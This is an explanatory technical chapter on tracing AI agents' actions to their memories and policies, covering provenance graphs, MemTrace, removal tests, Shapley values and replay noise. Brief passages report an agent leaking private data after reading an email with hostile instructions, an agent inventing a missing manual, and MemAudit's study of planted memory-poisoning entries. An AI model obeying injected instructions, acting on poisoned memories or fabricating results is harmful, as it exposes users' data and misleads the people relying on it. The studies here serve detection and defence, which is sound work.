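Tracing gets harder when the agent blends behaviours, for example by averaging the values that two policies assign to each action. In an invented case, policy 1 values a refund at 5, store credit at 4 and informing at 1, while policy 2 values them at 1, 4 and 5. The averages are 3, 4 and 3, so the agent offers store credit, which neither policy would have chosen alone. Each policy contributes half of the winning value, and removing either one changes the action, so naming a single source policy would be wrong. Hunt and colleagues show that averaging is too optimistic when the policies disagree about what to do, because it assumes the agent can earn the full return of both at once.

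Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021), in *The Option Keyboard*, blend the goals instead. Each basic skill is a "key" with its own artificial reward $e_i$, and a weighted sum of these rewards defines a "chord":

$$e = \sum_i w_i e_i$$

If $e_1$ rewards walking and $e_2$ rewards grasping, $e_1 + e_2$ favours doing both and $e_1 - e_2$ favours walking without grasping. The agent evaluates every skill under the combined reward and takes the action with the highest value, as before. One of the available actions is to stop, after which a higher-level learner, called the player, chooses new weights.

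Some skill still has the highest value at each step, but the blended action may be one that no basic skill would produce. To measure how often this happened, Barreto and colleagues used a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart. They sampled 100,000 requested directions and compared the value of the selected action with the value of the action each skill would produce. They credited the selected action to the skill with the smallest difference in value if that difference was at most 0.15, and otherwise to a combination of skills. The robot relied mostly on its basic skills near the three trained directions and on combinations further away. This pattern is expected if the rule works, but the exact proportions depend on the 0.15 cut-off. Two quite different leg movements may also have almost the same value, so the rule can credit a movement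 to a skill that would not have produced it.

In the version that Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, describe, a trained network $\omega$ can choose different weights at every step:

$$\pi(s,\mathbf{w}) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot\omega(s,\mathbf{w})$$

An agent can avoid part of the linearity problem by changing the weights as it acts. In one test, an agent learned this way to collect every item of one type before touching the other, a rule that no fixed set of weights on the two item types can express. A shop agent could similarly learn to penalise refunds only when they were not due, provided its library contained suitable policies for both situations.

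Alegre and colleagues also logged the winning policy at each step of a simulated drive, in which the agent had to go fast and keep to the rightmost lane. One policy won for the first 10 steps, while other cars occupied that lane. The agent then turned right and switched to a policy trained for driving in the rightmost lane, before returning to the first policy at step 20. This log is far easier to follow than the individual actions, which alternated between steering left, steering right, accelerating and idling during the first 10 steps. However, this is only one example, and the log doesn't show why the network chose those weights.

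The extra network also makes a wrong reward harder to correct. The shop can still change $\mathbf{w}$ from (1, 0) to (1, −0.5), but the agent now multiplies its successor features by the weights that $\omega$ produces from $\mathbf{w}$. If the network has not learned to produce suitable weights for the new $\mathbf{w}$, the refunds may continue, and the engineer will have to retrain the network even though every total in $\psi$ is correct.

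## Recording where each memory came from and where it was used

Tracing a language-model agent's action to its memories depends on what the developers chose to record when the agent wrote and retrieved each memory. The agent reads its memories as text, so an engineer can't trace the action by repeating a calculation.

### What to log

Suppose the shop's agent refunds a late parcel after reading about a past refund. A useful record of that decision would contain at least the following, with invented values:

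| What to record | Example | Why an engineer needs it later |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Episode 212, version 3 | The agent may have rewritten the entry since |
| Source | Conversation of 14 May | To compare the entry with what happened |
| Stored utility at the time | 0.92 | The score may have changed, and it may have affected retrieval |
| Search query and rank | "Late parcel, unhappy customer"; first of five | To see why this entry came up and others did not |
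| Exact text shown | The first 200 words of the entry | The software may have cut a long entry short |
| Resulting action | Refund of £24 on order 5531 | To connect the memory to one particular action |

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording which agent wrote each memory and how, for example by summarising a document or inferring a preference. Rerunning a decision that used a memory would also require the rest of the prompt, the model version and the settings that control randomness.

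Entries that the agent never saw can also help explain its actions. *MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a shared memory for several agents that logs both the entries it selected and those it withheld because the agent lacked permission to read them. If the shop's current refund policy was withheld, that could explain why the agent followed an old episode instead. The system ranks entries by similarity multiplied by a measure of trust in their origins, and returns at most five per search. It also logs the two scores separately, so an engineer can tell whether an entry ranked low because it was off topic or because its origins had a low trust score.

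The log also needs to keep original records that nobody can overwrite. The system in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) keeps the full history in fixed pages of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), each with a permanent identifier. Every summary links to the pages it summarizes, so the original evidence is still available if the agent later rewrites a summary badly.

### Why a log in time order is not enough

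A chronological log works well for an episode that stays as the agent first wrote it, but badly once the agent makes memories from other memories. In an example from *Forget the Lineage* (2026), Alice tells an agent on Monday that her new door code is 74200. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate fact, "Alice has a new door code". On Tuesday it uses the summary to write a weekly profile.

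An engineer looking for everything that came from Alice's message could search the log for 74200, but would miss the fact because it doesn't contain that number. Looking at everything the agent wrote after the message would include a lot of unrelated material.

A provenance graph records which data and operations produced each memory and each action. In the version that *Forget the Lineage* uses, every item has links to its parents, the earlier items from which the agent made it. For any set of items $\Phi$, an engineer can then find everything that descends from it:

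$$Cl(\Phi) = \Phi \cup \{o : Anc(o) \cap \Phi \neq \emptyset\}$$

Here $Anc(o)$ is the set of all ancestors of item $o$, so the formula collects the items in $\Phi$ and all their descendants. For Alice's message, it collects the message, the summary, the fact and the profile. For a misleading refund episode, it would include any general rule the agent drew from the episode and any script based on that rule. The same links could carry a corrected score to all of these items.

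Overwriting causes a different problem, because an entry can remain in memory but lose a detail the agent later needs. *MEMTRACE* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of this in Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from conversations and revises them. One entry recorded that a user had a new tennis racket from a sports shop downtown. An update changed it to say that the user was working on their tennis with a new racket, so the agent could no longer answer a question about where the racket came from. The paper's tracing software records each rewrite as a separate version in the graph, so an engineer can find the update that removed the shop.

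The recorded links can include too many sources or too few. In the door-code example, the agent read all of Monday's messages before writing the fact, so all of them are its parents. The fact would then count as a descendant of a message about lunch. Links are likely to be missing when a model cites its own sources. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that such citations may cover only part of the history behind a memory. Its method checks each memory against the cited passages and then against a wider search of the history. If only the wider search supports the memory, the content was sound but the record of its origins was incomplete. Extra links are usually a smaller problem for tracing than missing ones, because an engineer can examine the extra sources and rule them out.

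Few systems keep records this detailed. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) counted 153 works that dealt with provenance out of 435, and most of those 153 offered static logs without the links needed for deletion and rollback.

### How MemTrace looks for the fault

Deng and colleagues used provenance graphs to find out why agents with memory gave wrong answers. Their method, MemTrace, works on a graph $\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{E})$ with two kinds of node. The variables $\mathcal{V}$ are pieces of data, such as messages, stored memories, prompts and answers. The operations $\mathcal{O}$ are steps, such as a search or a call to a language model, that turn some variables into others. The edges $\mathcal{E}$ link each operation to its input and output variables.

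The researchers produced these graphs by adding tracing statements to each memory system's source code. The statements record links as the program runs, which is more reliable than asking a model to reconstruct them from a log. But the graph contains only the operations and variables that someone chose to trace.

For example, suppose a customer tells a shop's agent in May to send future parcels to her office at 12 Mill Lane, and the agent stores this correctly. In June she mentions a promotion, and the agent rewrites the entry as "works in an office, recently promoted". In July she asks where her replacement parcel is going, and the agent gives her home address. Someone who examined only the July conversation might blame the search or the model's answer, but the agent had dropped the address from the entry in June.

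MemTrace looks for what Deng and colleagues call the earliest decisive faulty operation. An operation qualifies if it meets two conditions:

1. It went wrong, and every operation upstream of it worked correctly.
2. The final answer would have been right if this operation had produced the correct output and everything downstream had then worked perfectly.

If several operations qualify, the earliest is the target:

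$$o^{*} = \arg\min_{o \in \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{G})} t_o$$

The set $\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{G})$ contains the qualifying operations, and $t_o$ is the time operation $o$ ran. In the example, $o^{*}$ is the June rewrite.

The second condition is hypothetical. Deng and colleagues do not rerun anything to check it, because repairing an early memory could mean replaying hundreds of later interactions, and a later step might still fail. An operation can therefore meet the definition even if repairing it alone would not have corrected the real answer. The definition also assumes a single fault. If separate errors had damaged two entries that an answer depended on, repairing only one would not be enough, so neither error would qualify. Deng and colleagues define a smallest set of faults for such cases but leave finding it to future work.

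A language model carries out the search as follows:

1. It receives a short list of starting points, made up of the question and up to eight original messages. Software chooses the messages by searching the history for text that resembles the question and the correct answer.
2. It takes the earliest variable on the list and inspects every operation that read or produced it.
3. If an operation handled the information correctly, the model adds the relevant outputs to the list and continues from there.
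4. It stops when it finds an operation that it judges decisive, or after 200 rounds.

In the parcel example, the search would probably start from the May message, which contains the address. It would show that the agent stored the message correctly, then follow the stored entry forwards to the June rewrite.

Deng and colleagues also tried a variant without the links. It turns each operation into a block of text, orders the blocks by time, and lets the model search them for words or patterns.

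### How often MemTrace finds it

The test set contains 160 failures, 40 from each of four memory systems. One system keeps the recent conversation as a single long text. Another, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), stores passages of the original conversation and searches them. Mem0 and EverMemOS both extract memories, but EverMemOS has a more elaborate search.

Three people labelled each case, and they found it hard. Before discussion, pairs of annotators disagreed on 3% to 46% of the cases they shared. They also set aside 67 apparent failures, 29% of the 230 cases they reviewed, because the question, its reference answer or the supporting evidence was faulty. This suggests that anyone investigating an apparent failure should first check those three things for errors.

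The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method named the same faulty operation as the annotators, with GPT-5.4 as the model:

| Method | Single long text | RAG | Mem0 | EverMemOS | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the log in one go | 0.0 | 52.5 | 5.0 | 17.5 | 18.8 |
| Searching operations by text | 7.5 | 87.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 46.3 |
| Following the graph | 20.0 | 65.8 | 59.2 | 7.5 | 38.1 |

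Both search methods clearly beat reading the log, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to the reading method. The logs were more than a million tokens long, and the researchers gave that method only the last 600,000, so it could not have found a fault in anything earlier.

Searching the graph did not beat text search overall. With text search, the model tended to jump to operations near the end, which worked well for RAG and EverMemOS because many of their failures occurred during retrieval or answering. Following the graph's links worked better for Mem0 and the single long text, where more of the faults arose while the system was writing or updating memories. Graph search took about 1.9 million tokens and four minutes per case, compared with 0.3 million tokens and one minute for text search.

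Naming the general type of error, such as a retrieval error, was easier, and all three methods did so correctly in 52% to 54% of cases. Reading the log was nearly as good as the other methods at this, but much worse at finding where the error happened. With a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, no method found the faulty operation in more than 14.2% of cases.

Even an imperfect search can help with repairs. Deng and colleagues used MemTrace to decide which of Mem0's three main prompts to rewrite (extracting facts, updating them or answering questions). After three rounds of rewriting, Mem0's score on conversations held back for testing rose from 59.08% to 66.70%. Without MemTrace, the same procedure lowered the score to 44.73%.

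That comparison exaggerates what tracing contributed. The version without MemTrace had to rewrite all three prompts after seeing only the final answering stage, so it was partly guessing. MemTrace was given a description of how Mem0 works and the messages that contained the evidence. In a separate test that left out the single-long-text system, these two aids raised the share of faulty operations MemTrace found from 44.2% to 58.3%.

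The bigger limitation is that MemTrace always receives the correct answer. A live shop rarely has one, and may not know that the agent made a mistake. Without the correct answer, the first step finds fewer of the relevant messages. A search that used the correct answer found 70.3% of them in its top eight results, compared with 62.2% when it used the system's own wrong answer and 59.5% when it used only the question. It would presumably also be harder to judge whether an operation lost something important. To apply the method to an unrequested refund, someone would first have to say what the agent should have done.

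### From a link to evidence of influence

Even a complete graph leaves open whether a memory changed the action. When a system retrieves ten memories and puts them all in the prompt, the graph will have a path from each of them to the answer. Wang and colleagues point out that a step may take in ten items and depend on only one. They therefore define separate relations, four of which matter here:

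| Relation | When it holds | In the refund case | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The software supplied the item to the step | The prompt contained the past refund | Read the log |
| Depend-on | Without the item, the step would have taken a different form | The agent would have refunded £10 instead of £24 | Replay or a similar test |
| Trigger | Without the item, the step would not have happened | The agent would not have issued a refund | Replay, unless the software starts the step automatically |
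| Support | The item's content justifies the step | The past refund shows that this customer is owed one | Judge the content by a stated standard |

These relations don't always occur together. A past refund may trigger a new one without supporting it, because one customer's refund is not evidence that another customer is owed one. A current policy document may support the right action even if the agent never read it. Calling all of these "the memory behind the action" would hide whether the agent followed a bad precedent or had a good reason.

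A log can narrow down which memories might have changed an agent's action, but even a more detailed log can't show which ones did without a replay or some comparable test. Wang and colleagues argue that developers who want to audit an agent should log each step and use the rest of their budget to make decisions replayable, rather than record every token. An engineer could then run a removal test on the memories that the log identifies.

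The agent's own explanation is even weaker evidence. A model may cite a memory that had no effect on its choice, or act on one that it never mentions. If a graph includes links that the model reported, it should distinguish them from links that the software observed.

### When agents ignore what they retrieve

*When Does Memory Help?* includes tests in which a fact, such as an agreed refund amount, changed between conversations. In these tests, the agent retrieved the correct value 55 times but acted on it only 30 times. Treating every retrieved memory as a cause of the agent's actions would have been wrong in the other 25 cases.

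The true proportion may be a little lower, because the test counted a value as used only if it appeared in the agent's tool calls. A person checked 100 episodes and agreed with the automatic count in 93 of them. In the other seven, they thought the agent had used the value, often in a different format.

When the researchers replaced a simple keyword search with one that compares meanings, the share of correct values that the agent ignored fell only from 53% to 45%. The recorded runs suggest this was partly because the search often returned the old and new values together without showing which was current. The agent might then average them, ask the user, or choose the old one. On tasks that required several facts, agents tended to act on those closest to the wording of the request. Showing the agent each memory's date and source might improve its decisions as well as make them easier to trace.

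An agent can also consider a memory and still not act on it. In a small extra test, Claude Opus 4.8 received the full history of a refund that a customer had renegotiated. In some runs it quoted the agreed amount but declined to pay and asked for a supervisor's approval instead, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claim. A count based on tool calls would record the memory as ignored, even though it may well have prompted the request for approval. The log therefore needs to include refusals and requests for help as well as completed actions.

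Summaries seem especially easy for agents to ignore. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the memories of four kinds of agent. Damaging the full records of past tasks usually made the agents much less successful, but damaging the short lessons drawn from those records usually made little difference.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an agent that stored only short lessons. Removing the lessons lowered its success on web tasks, but replacing their text with meaningless symbols had almost no effect, and sometimes success rose slightly. They suggest that the agent may have benefited from having a block of text in that position, regardless of its content. They mainly measured task success, so they could have missed changes in individual actions that did not affect the result. Some of the lessons were also too vague to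 be much use, so ignoring them did little harm. Still, a provenance graph could correctly trace a lesson from its original episodes to the prompt even when the agent would have done just as well with meaningless symbols in its place.

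## Removing or changing a memory to see whether the action changes

Suppose the log shows that the shop's agent had five past episodes in its prompt when it issued the refund. An engineer can rerun the decision without one of them and see whether the agent still issues a refund. The result of this removal test depends on what else is in the prompt, what replaces the episode, and how many times the engineer runs the test.

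### Adding the history one piece at a time

Qian and colleagues begin by adding material instead of removing it. Their method, agentic attribution, splits the agent's history into components, such as a user's message, a retrieved memory or the result of a tool call. It then works as follows:

1. The model receives only the first component, and the software records the log-probability that the model gives to the action the agent eventually took.
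2. The software adds the next component and records the log-probability again, and continues until the whole history is in place.
3. Each component's score is the change it produced.

$$L_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i), \qquad g_i = L_i - L_{i-1}$$

Here $a$ is the action, $C_i$ is a component and $g_i$ is its gain. The model only has to score an action already in the record, so it generates nothing new. A gain of 2.3 means the component made the action ten times as likely. That could be a rise from 0.05 to 0.5 or from 0.0001 to 0.001, so a component can have a large gain and still leave the action very unlikely.

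The second stage looks for the responsible sentences within the highest-scoring components. Each sentence $s$ gets two scores:

$$\text{Drop}(s) = L(\text{all}) - L(\text{all without } s), \qquad \text{Hold}(s) = L(s \text{ alone}) - L(\text{all})$$

"All" means the history up to and including the component. Drop measures how much support the action loses without the sentence, and Hold measures how well the sentence supports the action by itself. The method ranks sentences by the sum of the two. For example, if the action has a probability of 0.80 with everything, 0.20 without the sentence and 0.40 with the sentence alone, Drop is 1.39, Hold is −0.69 and the total is 0.69. (The term for the full history cancels, so the total simply compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence.)

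Qian and colleagues tried this on eight recorded runs by the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which also did the scoring. They designed seven of the tasks and took the other, the wrong-answer search task, from a public benchmark.

| What the agent did | Component with the largest gain |
|---|---|
| Recommended a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be frugal | The user's report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself |
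| Moved a delivery to the garage in a rainstorm | The memory lookup that recorded the storm |
| Suggested gentle exercise to a user with a knee injury | The agent's own earlier reply about the injury |
| Leaked private data | An email containing hostile instructions |
| Answered two questions from a document correctly | The user's questions |
| Gave a wrong answer after a web search | The first page of search results |
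| Invented a manual for a report it could not find | The user's detailed request |
| Added up a purchase list correctly | The contents of the file |

These results are plausible, but in the knee-injury case the method ranked the agent's earlier reply above the memory the agent later retrieved. Both repeated what the user had said about the injury, so an engineer looking for the original cause would still have to trace the reply back to the user's message.

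To compare methods, five people marked the sentences they thought had most likely contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. Drop plus Hold ranked one of these sentences first at an average rate of 0.9375. The rate was 0.8125 both for removing one sentence at a time and for ContextCite, which fits a simple linear model to the results of many random removals. With eight cases, the difference equals one case. The annotators judged what looked relevant, which may not be what influenced the model's action.

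The gains also depend on the order in which the components are added. In an invented example, the agent has two similar refund episodes, A and B. The probability of a refund is 0.20 with neither in the prompt, 0.76 with A alone, 0.78 with B alone and 0.80 with both. If A comes first, its gain is log(0.76/0.20) = 1.34 and B's is log(0.80/0.76) = 0.05. If B comes first, its gain is 1.36 and A's is 0.03. Following the order of events makes sense when later steps depend on earlier ones, which is why Qian and colleagues do it. But several memories returned by one search have no natural order, so giving the first one most of the credit would be arbitrary.

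The method also needs the probability the model assigns to a given text, which an engineer can compute for an open model but often can't get from a commercial service. It scores the exact wording of the action, so if the agent could have issued the same refund in different words, a change in the wording's probability may not match the change in the probability of a refund.

### Removing memories after something has gone wrong

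Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, use removal tests to find the entries behind harmful behaviour that has already happened. For each harmful event, their system removes the retrieved memories one at a time and replays the event:

$$I_m = H(y) - H(y_{-m})$$

$H$ is 1 for a harmful result and 0 for a harmless one, $y$ is the original result, and $y_{-m}$ is the result without memory $m$. The score is therefore 1 if removing the memory prevented the harm and 0 if it didn't. The system adds up each memory's scores over all events before it deletes anything, so one deletion can't affect later tests.

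It also gives each entry a contradiction score, $A_m$. A separate language model compares the entry with others on similar subjects, and the score rises with the number and strength of the contradictions. After rescaling both scores, the system ranks the entries by:

$$D_m = 0.6\,\tilde{I}_m + 0.4\,\tilde{A}_m$$

It then removes the entries at the top of the ranking.

In the tests, an attacker had planted misleading entries through ordinary conversations with the agent. These caused wrong answers in a question-answering task and unwanted purchases in a simulated online shop. They made up 20% of the store in the first task and 15% in the second. The table shows how often the harmful behaviour still occurred after different ways of choosing which entries to remove:

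| Entries removed | Questions, GPT-4o | Questions, DeepSeek | Shopping, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Random entries | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.3% |
| Most frequently retrieved | 67.0% | 73.0% | 69.2% |
| Most at odds with their nearest neighbours | 58.0% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| Highest replay score | 32.0% | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| Highest contradiction score | 46.0% | 49.0% | 47.2% |
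| Highest combined score | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

The first three selection methods removed as many entries as the combined score did, so the improvement came from choosing the right entries to remove. Retrieval frequency was a poor guide to which entries those were.

I would still be cautious about the zeros. They depend on the weight of 0.6 given to the replay score. With GPT-4o on the question task, a weight of 0.4 left 34% of the harmful behaviour and a weight of 0.8 left 29%. Someone auditing a real store would not know the best weight in advance. The researchers also measured the improvement on the same tasks that they had used to find the harmful entries, so the results say little about failures that nobody has seen yet. (For DeepSeek, the paper reports 10% in its main results but 0% for the same setting in its tests of density.)

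Those density tests show that removing entries stops working once too many are planted. When planted entries made up 25% of the store, harmful behaviour on the question task returned to between 40% and 70%, depending on the model. At 50%, it was between 90% and 100%. The shopping agents failed in the same way at 24%. With so many bad entries, removing one left others to produce the same behaviour, and the bad entries no longer looked unusual because they were consistent with each other. In such cases, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the store or cleaning all of it.

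Deleting a memory is also a drastic response to an uncertain test. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead multiplies each entry's similarity to the request by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight of a suspect entry shrinks over repeated checks, so the agent retrieves it less often, while the weight of an entry that appears sound and useful can recover. The system identifies suspect entries by making small random changes to the stored vectors, without replaying any decisions. An engineer could apply the same kind of weight after a removal test, which would keep the memory available if the test was wrong.

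### What takes the removed memory's place

If the engineer deletes episode A from the store and reruns the search, the next-best match takes its place, as in episodic control. If that match is another successful refund, the agent may issue a refund again, and A will appear to have had no effect.

An engineer who wants to know whether reading episode A caused this refund should keep the other episodes in the prompt fixed. Rerunning the search without A tests something more practical: whether deleting A would have prevented the refund. The two tests can give different results without either being wrong.

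The formula in *MemAudit* involves rerunning the search. In the question task, however, Tan and colleagues could remove a memory directly from the recorded prompt. In the shopping task, the log did not identify the retrieved entries, so they had to search again after each removal. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) freezes the retrieved set before testing, so a change in the result can't come from a newly retrieved memory.

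Even with a frozen set, removing a memory both shortens the prompt and takes away the memory's content. Zhao and colleagues found that, in some cases, removing an agent's stored lessons lowered its success but replacing them with meaningless symbols did not. A second replay with unrelated text of the same length in place of the memory would help an engineer separate the two effects.

### When two memories have the same effect

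Removal tests have a more basic problem when memories duplicate each other. In the invented example with episodes A and B, the results are:

| Memories in the prompt | Probability of a refund |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 |
| B only | 0.78 |
| A only | 0.76 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

Removing memory A alone lowers the probability of the action by 0.02, and removing memory B alone lowers it by 0.04, but removing both lowers it by 0.60. An engineer who ran only the first two tests might conclude that neither memory mattered much.

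Yang and colleagues prove that removing one memory at a time can hide harm completely. If either of two memories is enough to cause the full harm, removing just one has no effect. One of their test cases asked which month someone had been in Italy. The answer was December, but two memories gave the same wrong answer, January, in different words. The agent scored 1.00 with neither memory and 0.50 with one or both, so removing only one did not help.

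A Shapley value deals with this by averaging a memory's effect over every order in which someone could add the memories to the prompt. There are two orders here:

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.76 − 0.20 = 0.56 | 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04 |
| B, then A | 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 | 0.78 − 0.20 = 0.58 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The values add up to 0.60, the whole difference that the two memories make together. For $K$ memories, the general formula is:

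$$\text{Sh}(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the full set of memories, $S$ is any subset of $N$ that leaves out memory $i$, and $v(S)$ is the probability of the action with only the memories in $S$ in the prompt. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the memories in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

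Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 745 cases in which they had added one or two wrong memories to long conversations. They used the average score for correct answers as $v$, so a harmful memory had a negative Shapley value. Their system hid the most harmful memories first and checked whether the answer improved. It hid them only for that question and left them in the store, because a memory that harms one answer may help another.

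When one memory was wrong, removal tests restored the correct answer in 87.2% of cases and Shapley values in 89.6%. When two wrong memories duplicated each other, removal tests restored it in 6.3% of cases and Shapley values in 68.4%. The researchers constructed these duplicates, so the results don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice. Still, a shop's agent that stores every successful refund would probably accumulate many nearly identical memories.

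An exact calculation can take a lot of computation because it has to test every possible set of memories, which means 32 sets for five memories, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Each set may also need many replays. Yang and colleagues reduce the number of sets by sampling 16 random orders of the memories. With ten memories, this would require testing at most 146 different sets.

But their tests used only about five memories, and 16 random orders can cover most of the 32 possible sets, so it would be simpler to test them all. Sixteen orders also give little assurance that any one estimate is accurate. Under the paper's error bound, an engineer would need about 4,200 orders to be 95% sure that all five estimates were within 0.05 of the exact values. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual errors may be much smaller, but 0.05 is also the system's threshold for calling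 a memory harmful.

Ordinary logs can't always replace these tests. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that if every search returns the same number of memories, the log can't determine the Shapley value of any memory, however many episodes it covers. Suppose every search returns two memories and the agent issues a refund 80% of the time. The refund rate without memories might be 20%, with each memory adding 30 percentage points, or 40%, with each adding 20. Both explanations fit every episode. Varying the number of memories returned can show which is correct. In one collection of questions, this and other changes to the search increased the share of memories with a measurable value from 0.1% to 79.7%, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

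A Shapley value also doesn't predict the effect of deleting a memory. A's value is 0.29, but the removal test showed that deleting A would lower the probability of a refund by only 0.02. Shapley values can become very small when a memory has many copies. If any one of 20 identical episodes were enough to raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.80, each would have a value of 0.03, and a threshold of 0.05 would miss them all.

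For these reasons, an engineer might start with something cheaper. If A and B look alike, one replay condition without both of them will reveal their joint effect. The following calculation then shows whether they overlap:

$$v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset) = 0.80 - 0.76 - 0.78 + 0.20 = -0.54$$

A result near zero would mean that their effects simply add together. A strongly negative result, as here, means that they largely duplicate each other, and a positive result means that each has a larger effect when the other is present.

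The Hold score in agentic attribution also helps, because it measures the effect of a memory on its own. If the customer's request stays in the prompt throughout, A's combined score is log(0.76/0.78) = −0.03. An irrelevant memory would score log(0.20/0.80) = −1.39, so A would still rank well above it.

### Swapping a robot's whole history

Removal tests show that a memory changed an action, but the change can be useless or wrong. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested this with robots whose correct action depended on the past. In one task, a simulated robot takes a block from a tray and later has to return it to the same tray. When it has to choose, the candidate trays are empty, so it can't tell by looking which one the block came from.

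The researchers built pairs of histories that led to exactly the same present but required different trays. They gave the robot's fixed policy each history in turn, with the same camera images, instructions and random settings. This let them test whether the action changed and whether each history led to the right tray.

The tested policy had completed the ordinary version of the task in all 20 attempts. Swapping the histories changed its action in all 64 pairs, but the policy chose the correct tray only 73% of the time. In just 20 pairs did it choose correctly with both histories under all three random settings. A robot can sometimes correct a bad choice later in the task, so a high success rate doesn't show that each decision followed from memory.

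The result was even clearer in another task, which involved swapping two blocks between trays. The robot's movements changed in all 24 pairs, but it always chose the same tray with both histories, so it was right for one and wrong for the other. Someone who compared only the movements would have concluded that memory affected every decision.

The policy did use the content of its memory, however. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the robot's history during the first task with one from an episode that required the opposite tray, the robot then headed for the tray in the replacement history in all 48 runs. It completed the assigned task in none of them, compared with 47 of 48 when it received its own history back.

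Replacing a whole history doesn't show which part matters, so the researchers also erased the robot's memory during the block-swapping task and restored only one small component. Success rose from 6 out of 36 attempts to 20, the same as when they rebuilt the whole memory, so that component accounted for all of the recoverable loss in this test.

The shop could run a similar test on its agent by writing two histories, one in which a manager approved a refund for this customer and one in which the manager refused it, then following both with the same message. If the agent apologises differently but issues a refund both times, its memory has changed the reply without affecting the decision.

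### Keeping the memory and changing the request

A memory can also contain a detail that leads the agent to the right action in one situation but misleads it in another. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, call this a false memory, even though the stored record may be accurate. They look for false memories by keeping the memory fixed and changing the request.

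For instance, if every refund episode in the shop's memory involves an angry customer, the agent may have learned to associate anger with refunds. An engineer could keep those episodes in the prompt and add a message from an angry customer who only wants to know the opening hours. If the agent issued a refund, that would suggest it was responding to the anger. The engineer could also try a message from a polite customer who is owed a refund, which the agent should still issue.

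Tran and colleagues tested three kinds of false memory with small sets of examples:

- **A misleading detail.** Every positive film review in the memory carried a tag. The new requests included negative reviews with the tag and positive reviews without it.
- **A change of setting.** The memory contained film reviews, but the new requests asked the model to judge the mood of tweets.
- **A conflict with earlier knowledge.** The memory used an unusual convention in which higher version numbers meant older software, and the new requests tested whether the model kept to it.

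Their method, FAME, does not wait for the answer. It uses the model's hidden state, the list of internal numbers from which the model goes on to produce its answer, and measures how the new request $q'$ moves it:

$$\Delta(q') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(M_{-i}, q') - h(M_{-i}, q_i)\big]$$

$M_{-i}$ is the memory without example $i$, $q_i$ is the request from that example, and $h$ is the hidden state. The method then checks whether the movement in $h$ fits the expected behaviour. When the answer should change, too little movement towards the new answer indicates a false memory. Movement too far outside the usual range also indicates one when the lesson should still apply. The size of the movement alone was a poor guide, because a small shift could be enough to change the answer.

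The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random false-memory case above a random sound one. Guessing would score 0.5. FAME scored 0.922 and 0.966 on the two versions of the misleading-detail test, 0.869 after a change of setting, and 0.762 on conflicting knowledge. On more realistic problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning, it scored between 0.716 and 0.861.

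These results are good, but the method needs access to the hidden state, and someone has to write the new requests and decide what the agent should do. Tran and colleagues argue that answers alone can't identify false memories, because the model's confidence was similar in false and sound cases. That conclusion seems too strong. The similarity shows that confidence is a poor signal, but an engineer who knows the right response to the opening-hours question can still check whether the agent offers a refund.

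### When replays disagree

Because the model's choices are partly random, one replay may differ from the original even if the engineer changes nothing. The agent in the A and B example would fail to issue a refund in one replay out of five with both memories still in place. An engineer therefore has to compare rates over many replays. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the refund rates with and without a memory, and each comes from $n$ independent replays, the standard error of the difference is:

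$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Removing A has an effect of 0.02, but with 100 replays of each version the standard error is about 0.06. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take about 3,300 replays of each version. Ten of each would usually be enough to detect the drop of 0.60 from removing both memories. Shapley values are also noisy. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) acknowledges that the method treats the model as if it always gave the same result for the same set of memories, and that averaging over many problems only partly removes the noise.

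Using the same random draws in both versions can reduce the noise. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) does this and also starts both versions from the same saved state. But fixing the random draws doesn't always make a replay exact. The order in which a server adds up numbers can depend on which other requests it is processing, and this produces tiny rounding differences that may change a close decision.

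In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) took small language models' solutions to maths problems, changed one word or part of a word where the model had been nearly undecided, and estimated how much the change affected the final answer. He then repeated the measurement with the same requests and the same random settings. The two measurements disagreed on whether the effect was positive, negative or zero in 9% to 23% of the places where at least one of them found an effect.

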